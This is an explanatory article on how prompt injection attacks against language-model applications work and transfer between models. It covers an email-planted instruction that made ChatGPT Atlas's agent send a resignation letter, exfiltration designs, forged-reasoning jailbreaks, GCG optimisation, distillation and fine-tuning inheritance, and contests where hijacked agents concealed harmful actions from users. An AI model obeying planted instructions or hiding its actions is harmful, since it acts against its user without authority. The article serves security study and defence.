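# How Prompt Injection Attacks Spread Between AI Models and the Applications Built on Them

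## What prompt injection is and why many applications share the same weakness

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI system that works by continuing the text it receives. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority over the application. The damage depends on what the application can do. A translation tool can do little worse than output nonsense, but an assistant with access to a mailbox may forward private emails to a stranger. Most companies that sell such software don't train their own models but pay to use one of a handful from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others, so an attack developed against one product may also work against many more.

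### One sequence of text

In an application built on a language model, the developer supplies standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user types a request. The software often also fetches outside material, such as a web page, a shared document or the contents of an inbox. As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a template then joins all of this text into one continuous sequence, with special markers to show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool. Only these markers tell the parts apart. The model has no protected place for the developer's instructions, and it processes a line from a stranger's email through the same computation as a line from the developer.

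Some model developers train their models to rank these sources, so that the system prompt outranks the user and fetched material is treated as information rather than instructions. This training makes models more likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types a fragment of database code into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defense, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and nothing in that process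 separates instructions from data.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activity to see how well the markers work. They wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained a classifier on the resulting activity, so it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took a conversation that included a model's private reasoning and relabelled all of it as user text. The reasoning still registered as the model's own at 85% probability, the same as with the correct labels, because its style outweighed the label. The classifier's measure of confusion about the source also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

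### An attack on an email assistant

In December 2025, OpenAI published a demonstration that shows an attack from start to finish. The target was the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which the model can read pages, click and type for the user. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, gives it tools and carries out the actions it chooses. OpenAI had trained another model to search for injections, and this was one of the attacks it found (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

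The attacker first emails the user, which requires only the user's address, not a password or access to the AI product. The email contains text that directs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the harness passes that request to the model together with the system prompt. While working on this, the agent reads the attacker's email, and the planted text joins the same sequence as the user's request. In the demonstration, the model treated the planted text as authoritative and produced the resignation letter as its next step. The harness carried out this step as it would any other, so the agent resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

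OpenAI found this in its own testing, and its agents are meant to ask for confirmation before they send an email, so an attentive user would have a chance to stop it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from an industry body, describes a variant that may be more valuable to attackers, in which hidden text makes the agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker (exfiltration). This requires an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside, a combination that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The resignation letter attack didn't need all three, since it stole nothing. The programmer Simon Willison makes the same point more generally in his series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025), writing that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do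 harm even without access to anything secret.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The resignation letter is an indirect injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the application reads. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. For example, a visitor might get a shop's chatbot to write computer code or print its system prompt.

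In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user wants the model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a drug. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is involved. A jailbreak involves a model provider and a user who wants to get round the provider's rules. An injection also involves the developer of an application, and the untrusted party may be either the user or whoever wrote the outside content. Willison (2024) instead looks at how the application works, and counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

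In practice, the term is used more loosely. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two standard catalogues of security risks, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection, as the vendor Pillar Security points out, so a figure for "prompt injection" may include jailbreaks. The methods also overlap, and Ye and colleagues used a single one both to extract forbidden answers and to hijack agents. The two attacks differ in the grounds on which a model could refuse. A request for drug synthesis is objectionable whoever makes it, but an injected instruction to send an email is objectionable only because its source lacks the authority to give it. Screening requests for dangerous content would therefore miss the email instruction.

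### Origins

Prompt injection became public on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples involving GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model. The model was told to translate a sentence, but it followed instructions contained in the sentence instead. A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He based the name on SQL injection because developers were building products on GPT-3 by combining a stranger's text with their own, the same practice that had caused the older problem. According to *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (Schulhoff, 2024), a security company called Preamble had probably found the attack earlier but did not publicise it at first.

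In November 2022, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro) measured how often simple handwritten attacks could replace an application's task with the attacker's (goal hijacking) or extract the application's hidden instructions (prompt leaking). Hijacking worked 58.6% of the time and leaking 28.6%, according to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Weaker models resisted the attacks better, according to the survey, because they were worse at following instructions of any kind, so general progress in models may not solve the problem.

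All of this was direct injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that the attacker did not have to be the user. Bing Chat, running on GPT-4 in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the page on screen, and instructions on that page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see them. They also described other routes, including emails, code repositories and text that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chatbot. They anticipated messages that would make an email assistant forward them to other people, like a computer worm.

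### Few models, many products

Perez and Ribeiro chose GPT-3 because it was the language model most products used at the time. The market has more suppliers now, but it is still narrow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and reports that most of them depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 17 of 20 deployed agents used closed models, and ten teams named Claude or GPT. Both samples are small, and a wider survey in the second paper found that 59% of deployed agents combined several models, so two products that share a model may use it for different jobs. Still, the Future of Life Institute (2026), in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, treats simultaneous failure of agents built on the same model as a separate threat.

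Every product built on a language model has this weakness because every language model reads its input as one sequence of text. Products built on the same model also share its reactions to specific wordings, so an attacker whose text works on one product has reason to try it on another. Whether the text will work on a different model is less clear and depends on how the models came to resemble each other.

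### The layers of a product and who can repair them

Two products built on the same model can differ in how vulnerable they are, because the model is one layer among several. The table below largely follows the Frontier Model Forum's division of these layers, but puts the application's own instructions in a separate row.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it | What a repair looks like |
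|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the sequence and produces the next step | The model's developer | More training against the attack, released as a new version |
| Filters | Flag suspicious inputs and outputs | The model provider; some application makers add their own | An updated filter around an unchanged model |
| Harness | Assembles the sequence, keeps memory, carries out actions | The application maker or a supplier of ready-made harnesses | Correct role markers, checks before an action |
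| Tools | Reach mail, files and websites | The tool's supplier; the application maker and user set permissions | Narrower permissions, approved recipients only |
| Application's own instructions | Tell the model its job and limits | The application maker or its business customer | A stricter system prompt |

Other firms divide agents into parts differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) counts the instructions as part of the harness and adds the environment, meaning the files and systems the agent can access.

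Repairs to the model and the filters lower the odds that an attack works, but a limit on tools holds whatever the model does. An agent that can send email only to approved addresses cannot forward an inbox to a stranger, even if it fully follows the injected instructions. The harness can also restore some of the separation between instructions and data that the model lacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted program code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in a planted email cannot silently become a command. Such limits make an assistant less useful. For example, one that ignores unknown senders will miss email from new customers.

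OpenAI could repair Atlas at several layers because it owns them. It trained a new version of the agent's model, strengthened the safeguards around it and delivered the update to all Atlas users. Control is divided among more parties in the chatbots that Kaya and colleagues studied, which small businesses add to their websites with third-party plugins. Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. A visitor could therefore insert a forged message that carried the developer's authority. The model's provider cannot easily fix this through training, because the forged message carries the same marker that the model has learned to trust. The site's owner can tighten the system prompt, but the plugin's maker has to fix the plugin. After the researchers reported the flaws, the maker of the most popular plugin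 did so, but many others remained vulnerable.

It is often unclear who should receive a report. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when customers and providers each had reason to think a breach was the other's problem, and calls for a similar agreement on who is responsible for what.

### Techniques and payloads

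"The same attack" can mean the same technique or the same payload. A technique is a general method, such as posing as an administrator, and a payload is the specific text that carries it out against one target. In the forged-reasoning attack of Ye and colleagues, the technique stays the same while the payload changes. The attacker inserts a passage that sounds like the model's private reasoning and concludes that the request is permitted. A helper model writes a new passage for each request, in the target's reasoning style. In chat tests, the attack worked on all six OpenAI models tried, which had resisted standard jailbreaks almost completely. Its success rates were between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 series and above 80% on the rest.

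The payloads were more fragile than the technique, which worked on six models. When the researchers rephrased the forged passages to keep the argument but not the style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Making the argument absurd had little effect (60%, against 63% for a plausible one). Someone who tested only a payload with the wrong style might have called the models safe, because that payload would mostly have failed.

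A filter that blocks a known phrase stops one payload, but David C warns that there are endless ways to reword it. Training has a similar limit if it teaches the model to recognise familiar attacks but not where text came from. Ye and colleagues believe current defences mostly work this way. A vendor's statement that it has fixed an attack means little until someone has retested the technique with different wording.

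### Three intervals

The measured length of a product's exposure depends on whether counting starts when an attack is discovered, reported to a vendor or published. Three intervals matter, and they can overlap.

The first interval, from discovery to reuse elsewhere, took days in 2022. On 15 September, four days after Goodside's examples appeared, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3 and answered posts about remote work. Willison records that large numbers of users attacked it and got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

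The second is the time from report to repair. Whoever controls the faulty layer has to make the repair, so if a flaw in the model is reported to an application maker, the report must be passed on before work can start. When OpenAI's head of security described the company's rapid-response systems in October 2025, Willison observed that a central provider can watch its entire user base for new patterns of attack. That should keep the time to repair short, although it doesn't help the first victims.

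Then the repair has to reach every application that needs it. A provider that runs a filter on its own servers can update it for all its customers at once. A new version of a model protects only the products that adopt it, and some teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running because their prompts and tests fitted the old behaviour and upgrading broke things. Small operators may not even notice that their chatbot has stopped working, and those who don't are unlikely to apply a security update quickly. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked 200 websites in September 2024, they found 162 with a visible chatbot, 37 of which did not work. Thirteen of those had run out of OpenAI credit, and two were still calling a model that no longer existed.

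## Why an attack on one model may work on another

A payload found on one model sometimes works on a model that a different company trained. Researchers have offered three explanations. The first is that developers train every model to follow instructions, and no model reliably obeys only those from the right source. The second is that models share training data, learn from one another's outputs or start from the same base model, and so acquire the same weaknesses. The third is that models come to encode text in similar ways internally, so text that misleads one also misleads others.

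All three may be partly true, but they predict transfer between different pairs of models.

| Explanation | Where an attack should carry | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | To any model that follows instructions well, whoever made it | Attacks that work on one developer's models and fail on equally capable ones |
| Inheritance | To models with common data, teachers or weights, even under different brand names | Weak transfer from a base model to its own fine-tuned versions |
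| Representation | To any model with a similar internal encoding, whatever its origin | Pairs of similar models between which attacks don't carry |

Most of the relevant experiments used jailbreaks, so the results may not apply fully to injections.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. In a single case, the attacker looks for

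$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}} P_{\theta}\big(\mathbf{y}^{*} \mid C(\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}, \mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}$ is the part of the agent's input that the attacker doesn't control, such as the system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions. The function $C$ places the attacker's text, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}$, inside something the agent will read, such as the body of an email. $P_{\theta}$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ responds to the agent's input with $\mathbf{y}^{*}$, the output the attacker wants, and "arg max" selects the $\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}$ that makes this probability highest. In the attack on ChatGPT Atlas, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}$ was the text planted in the email and $\mathbf{y}^{*}$ was the step that produced the resignation letter.

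An attacker often doesn't know what the user will ask. A universal attack therefore uses one text for $k$ different cases, numbered by $i$, each with its own fixed input and its own desired output:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_{\theta}\big(\mathbf{y}^{*(i)} \mid C(\mathbf{x}_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}, \mathbf{x}_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The sum is of the chances of success, so a text that works half the time in each of ten cases gives a higher total than one that always works in a single case and never in the others. In the experiments, the shared text was a wrapper, with one part before and one after whatever instruction the attacker wanted carried out.

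An injected payload can leave out details that the application supplies. An agent's input already lists its tools, their names and the format of their arguments, and it often contains the addresses or file names that an attacker would need. The payload only has to steer the model towards using them. Hofer and colleagues relied on this when they optimised payloads to make the model write a plain sentence agreeing to act. This worked better than optimising for the exact tool call, which is written in code, is long and breaks if one character is wrong. After agreeing, the model built the call itself from the tool descriptions in its input. The same payload can therefore work in two applications whose email tools have different names.

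Attackers sometimes produce a universal attack, one that works across many requests, without aiming for one. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) optimised strings for single harmful requests to the open model Mistral-7B. They used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box method that swaps tokens in a string until the desired output becomes likely. They then attached the strings unchanged to unrelated requests. The strings worked 51.3% of the time, and poorly optimised strings did about as well as well-optimised ones.

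However, both formulas contain only one $\theta$, so neither requires the text to work on a second model with different weights. If it does work on a second model, the two models must respond to it in the same way for some other reason. Each of the three explanations is a possible reason.

### Obedience to any instruction

Like style, other cues under the attacker's control can outweigh the role markers. Ye and colleagues found that these cues include the position of the text and a plain statement that what follows comes from the user. If models from every developer rely on such cues, one convincing passage should mislead many of them.

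In a large public competition, attacks that broke the most resistant models also worked widely on others, while attacks that broke weak models mostly worked only on other weak models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) suggests that an attack strong enough to overcome heavy safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, but nobody looked inside the models to check this interpretation. The pattern may also arise because badly written attacks fail against resistant models, so the ones that succeed are better written.

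Models' ability to follow instructions cannot alone explain the results of Hofer and colleagues. GCG strings optimised on a small Qwen model kept much of their effectiveness on larger Qwen models but almost entirely failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which follow instructions at least as well. The type of payload probably matters. A GCG string is mostly meaningless to a human reader, and its effect depends on how a particular model responds to unusual sequences of tokens. A message that poses as an administrator's order works through its meaning, which any competent model can interpret. The instruction-following explanation is therefore more convincing for attacks in plain language.

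### Weaknesses passed on in training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, draw a similar line but explain it through training data. They call a prompt data-specific if, in natural language itself, prompts of that kind tend to lead to harmful responses. Models trained on much the same text should all learn this association, so for every model $i$

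$$p_i(x) \approx q(x)$$

In this formula, $q(x)$ is the likelihood of prompt $x$ appearing with a harmful response in the true distribution of language, and $p_i(x)$ is the same likelihood under model $i$. Model-specific prompts, which include most GCG strings, have a much higher likelihood under one model than in the language as a whole, so they generally fail on other models.

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write a prompt that might have come before it. They kept the prompts that worked on Llama3-8B and tried them on five other models, including two versions of Llama3-8B hardened against attack. These prompts transferred considerably better than GCG strings. The researchers assumed that the models' training data overlapped and never varied the overlap, so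 the experiment doesn't show that common data was the reason. Natural-sounding prompts might also transfer because their meaning is clear to any model.

Fine-tuned models allow a more direct test, since their common origin is certain. A company that wants its own model usually starts from a released one and trains it further on its own data. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, imitated this by fine-tuning eight open chat models, each on five tasks such as coding and mathematics. They searched for jailbreaks using only the parent models. Prompts made on a fine-tuned model's own parent worked significantly better against it than prompts made on unrelated models.

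They also looked for signs of this inheritance inside the parent model. They fed it prompts that had already broken it, recorded its internal activity at each layer (one of the successive steps in a model's computation), and trained a simple classifier to predict which prompts would also break the fine-tuned versions. For versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more when it used activity from about the 15th layer onward. Each test used a version left out of the classifier's training, and the result held even when that version had been fine-tuned on mathematics and the others had not.

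Tan and colleagues then used the classifier to steer an attack's search towards prompts likely to carry over. Averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of each parent, success rates ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%, compared with 9.4% to 39.6% for ordinary GCG prompts made on the same parents. The attacker needed no access to the fine-tuned models. They suggest the attack works because harmless fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal structure in place, including the parts that safety training shaped. All the parents had been through safety training before release, so the experiment shows that weaknesses can be inherited from a finished chat model, but not which of them originated in the pretraining data.

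Models can also inherit weaknesses without sharing any weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did this with three pairs of models from different families. In one pair, Google's Gemma-2 27B was the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B was the student. The students learned from the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and the researchers never asked the teachers anything harmful. To preserve the students' safety training, the researchers also mixed in each student's own refusals of harmful requests.

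After this training, jailbreaks that worked on a student were more likely to work on its teacher in all three pairs, whether they came from a fixed collection of known jailbreaks or were newly optimised on the student. This is strong evidence for inheritance because the researchers changed the relationship between two models and then saw transfer increase. An attacker could also use this method to prepare a substitute for a closed model by asking the closed model ordinary questions, which a provider would have little reason to block.

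### What "family" means

An experiment in *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the usual way of grouping models, by developer and name, can be a poor guide to whether an attack on one model will work on another. Under that grouping, all Llama models count as one family. The experiment tested a denial-of-service attack, in which a short prompt makes a model produce an extremely long answer and ties up the provider's hardware. The researchers searched for such prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They then sent the same prompts to other models, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

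Four other 70- and 405-billion-parameter models with Llama in their names gave answers below 800 tokens. Many answers from R1, and from Qwen models fine-tuned on the R1 data, reached the 4,096-token limit. Four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0 and Kimi v2, mostly stopped before 800 tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that the weakness probably came from fine-tuning rather than from the Llama design.

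This supports inheritance and counts against the idea that a shared architecture is enough for an attack to transfer. But all the prompts came from a single source model, and the attack may be a special case. R1's answers contain long stretches of reasoning, so a model might learn from them to write too much. A tendency to obey injected instructions might depend less on the R1 data.

Attacks did transfer between the related models that Tan and colleagues tested, because their fine-tuned models started with the parent's weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't contain the weights of the 8-billion one. Angell and colleagues note that developers often distil their smaller models from larger ones or train them on the same data, which may be why attacks transferred between the Qwen models that Hofer and colleagues tested. In ThinkTrap, the source model had later been trained on another developer's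 data, and its weaknesses reflected that data.

A model's brand name helps predict whether an attack will transfer only to the extent that it reflects shared weights or training. Someone assessing whether a published attack threatens a product would want to know which weights its model started from and which other models' answers it was later trained on. Two products sold under different model names may share a weakness because their models were trained on answers from the same model, and customers may have no way to find this out.

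### Similar representations

The distillation experiment also fits the representation explanation, because the students' internal encoding of prompts became more like the teachers' as transfer rose. Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model encoded most similarly. They measured the similarity of two models by the overlap between their lists, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical lists). For the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

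They compared 20 open models in the same way, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. Here they measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, so high similarity seems to come with transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer.

Models from one developer tend to have both similar representations and similar training, so the training might explain a correlation between representational similarity and attack transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues analyzed pairs of models within and across families separately. Within families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91. Across families it was −0.34, meaning that attacks transferred slightly less well between more similar models, and it was negative on all four measures of similarity they tried. The sample was only 13 models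 in three families, but the relationship should not reverse if similar representations caused transfer by themselves. Wertheizer and colleagues also cite *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that overlapping training data drives both similarity and transfer, in which case similarity would be largely a sign of common training.

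Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless believe that attacks transfer because models share representations, and they built a defence on that basis. It trains a model to encode harmful prompts differently from a chosen reference model. On Mistral, the success rate of transferred GCG attacks fell from 36% to about 1%. However, the training also pushed the model towards refusing. When the researchers removed the part that separates the representations and kept the rest, transferred attacks failed just as completely, but the model refused many more harmless requests. The separation therefore made the defence more usable but was not needed to stop the attacks, so the result does not prove that shared representations cause transfer.

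There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that text attacks need similar representations to transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) considers a simplified network that turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two transformations cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input. Any attack on the input therefore harms both equally, even if their representations are very different.

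The outcome changes if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation. This shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which are generally unequal. If the attack is optimised on the first network, $Q$ is a random rotation and the representation has $H$ dimensions, the second shift is on average roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ the size of the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over 1%.

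Experiments on real models were consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. These worked on the model they were made for but had little effect on others. Text strings did transfer in a test of 16 models that handle both images and text. Strings optimised on two of the models succeeded on the other 14 at rates from 0 to 100%, and there was some sign that they transferred better to models built on the same language model.

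An injection in an email is text, so it can transfer between two models that respond to it alike, even if they encode it differently. Distillation makes a student model both respond and encode text more like its teacher, so the experiment by Angell and colleagues can't show which similarity causes transfer. The evidence for common training is stronger, because transfer was linked to shared weights in one set of experiments and to a teacher's answers in another. That evidence doesn't explain why the same plainly worded message works on two models with little common history, for which instruction following remains the more plausible explanation.

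### From reading an instruction to acting on it

All of these explanations assume that something inside the model turns planted text into an action. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tried to find where this happens. They first gave models the same command in two roles, as a request to carry out and as part of a note to summarise. They varied the wording and punctuation so that neither would reveal the role. A classifier reading the internal activity of Qwen-2.5-7B could still tell the roles apart, scoring 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for Llama-3.1-8B was almost the same.

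Yu and colleagues then used causal tracing, which involves copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They used pairs of requests, one that called for a weather tool and one for a calculator. From the weather run, they copied into the calculator run only the component of the state along the direction separating instructions from data. In Qwen, doing this at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice of tool, but it switched the choice in 82% of cases at layer 18 and 98% at layer 22. Copying everything except that component switched the choice in at most 7% of cases.

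The model's state therefore distinguished instructions from data in earlier layers, but changing this signal affected the action only in later ones. Yu and colleagues found a similar late effect in real attack runs. They paired runs in which an agent had resisted an injection with runs in which it had obeyed one, and swapped their full internal states at layer 20. After the swap, agents that had resisted carried out the attack 65.4% of the time, and agents that had obeyed did so 15.2% of the time.

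This makes the instruction-following explanation more specific. At least when nobody has disguised the source, a model may contain usable information about whether a command is an instruction or data and still act on it. Llama also became sensitive to copied states only in its later layers, so models from different developers may fail at a similar stage. The tracing shows that altering the signal changes the action, but it doesn't prove that an untouched model relies on the signal in the same way. Yu and colleagues also didn't test whether attacks transfer between models.

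They tested whether a defence carries over between models by weakening the internal signal associated with successful attacks. They had to estimate the direction of that signal separately for each model, and even within one model it depended on where the planted text came from. In Qwen, using a direction learned from simple tool outputs reduced the success rate of attacks through such outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but hardly affected attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory. In Llama, a fixed direction gave no protection against attacks adapted to the defence. An attacker can send the same email to every model, but a developer using this method would have to refit it for each model and each source of text.

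## Competitions and benchmarks: which attacks carry over between models

Much of the research on why attacks transfer used jailbreaks and small open models. The fullest evidence on injections against commercial models comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, participants tried to hijack 13 models from 2025 for a share of $40,000. Gray Swan then reran some of the successful attacks on the other models.

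### How the Arena worked

The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as a shopping or email service, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario started partway through a conversation, with one blank for the attacker to fill, such as the body of a marketing email. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The attacker's text has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

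An attack had to make the agent take the harmful action, and usually the agent's reply to the user also had to give no hint of it. Gray Swan judged the two conditions separately. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call or change, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 against criteria written for the scenario, with a pass mark of 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model. Concealment matters because users mostly read an agent's reply and seldom its log of actions.

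The website hid each model behind an invented name, different for each participant, so nobody could pick out a model with a reputation for weakness. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Gray Swan also asked providers to switch off the filters they normally run around their models, and it disabled step-by-step reasoning in most models that had it. The results therefore describe models on their own, and a finished product may do better or worse.

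### How often attacks succeeded

The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, which used 37 of the scenarios, attackers beat Gemini in all 37 and Opus in 13. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) had called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date, which is consistent with these results because Google was comparing it with its own earlier models.

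The reported rates would have been about twice as high for Gemini and four times as high for Opus if the contest had also counted hijackings that were not concealed. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those satisfied the second judge. Opus took it in roughly 2% of attempts, and about a quarter of those satisfied the second judge.

General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gray Swan concludes that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

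Gray Swan treats its success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack these advantages. I think the bound applies only to an average attempt by a mixed crowd, and a skilled attacker who keeps trying may do much better.

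The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the results also depend heavily on what a few people chose to try.

### Rerunning the attacks on other models

For the transfer experiment, Gray Swan took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. It ran each attack once against the 13 original models and two additions, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning. It left out the 230 attacks on graphical interfaces for four models that cannot read images.

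The results depended strongly on which model an attack had first beaten.

| Model the attacks first beat | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (repeats) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

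An attack that beat Opus was therefore a threat to every other model in the test, but success against the open model Qwen3 VL barely predicted success against Opus. Gray Swan considered 95 of the Qwen attacks safe enough to publish because they did not work on any closed model.

Attacks often failed even when Gray Swan repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. A model's answers vary from run to run, and an attack could enter the collection after a single lucky success. At least half of the attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked on them again. The same was true of a few of the weakest models, while attacks on the rest worked again less often. Transfer rates should be compared with these repeat rates. If an attack works half the time on the model it originally beat, a 44% success rate on another model is only slightly lower. Bad luck also cannot explain why the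 Qwen attacks failed on Opus, since at least half of them worked again on Qwen.

The collection has other weaknesses. Only 44 attacks came from Opus, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, or more if several attacks were variants of one idea. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than they were when first written.

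The overall rates for each target also need careful interpretation, because most of the attacks were ones that had first worked on weak models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the source of 344 attacks and Opus of 44. Across the whole collection, 53% of attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5%, or about 67, worked on Opus. At least 22 of those 67 had already worked on Opus before. Of the attacks that came from other models, less than 2% worked on Opus.

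### The arithmetic behind the asymmetry

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry between resistant and weak models, and its simpler design shows how some of it can arise from counting alone. The benchmark tested six models on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Its 35 injections combine seven principles of human persuasion, such as social proof, with five known ways of manipulating models, such as planted reasoning. Pairing these with 18 everyday tasks gave 630 cases. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site. This happened in 13% of cases for GPT-5, 43% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% on average.

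Of the cases in which GPT-5 fell for the attack, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell for 90%. In the other direction the figure was only 56%. But nobody had developed these attacks on one model and carried them to another. Every model faced the same 630 cases, so transfer here means the overlap between two lists of successes. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the cases that hijacked models $A$ and $B$, then

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A|},\qquad T_{B\to A}=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_B|}$$

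The numerator is the same in both directions. GPT-5 had 80 failures, Sonnet 3.7 had 128, and they shared 72, which is 90% of GPT-5's failures and 56% of Sonnet 3.7's. The model with fewer failures will always look like the better source of attacks, even if there is nothing special about the attacks that succeeded against it.

Llama 4 Maverick fell for only 17% of the attacks, and the ones that succeeded worked on the other models between 57% and 78% of the time, much like attacks that succeed against a resistant model. But Maverick completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks without any attack, so many injections may have failed because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out.

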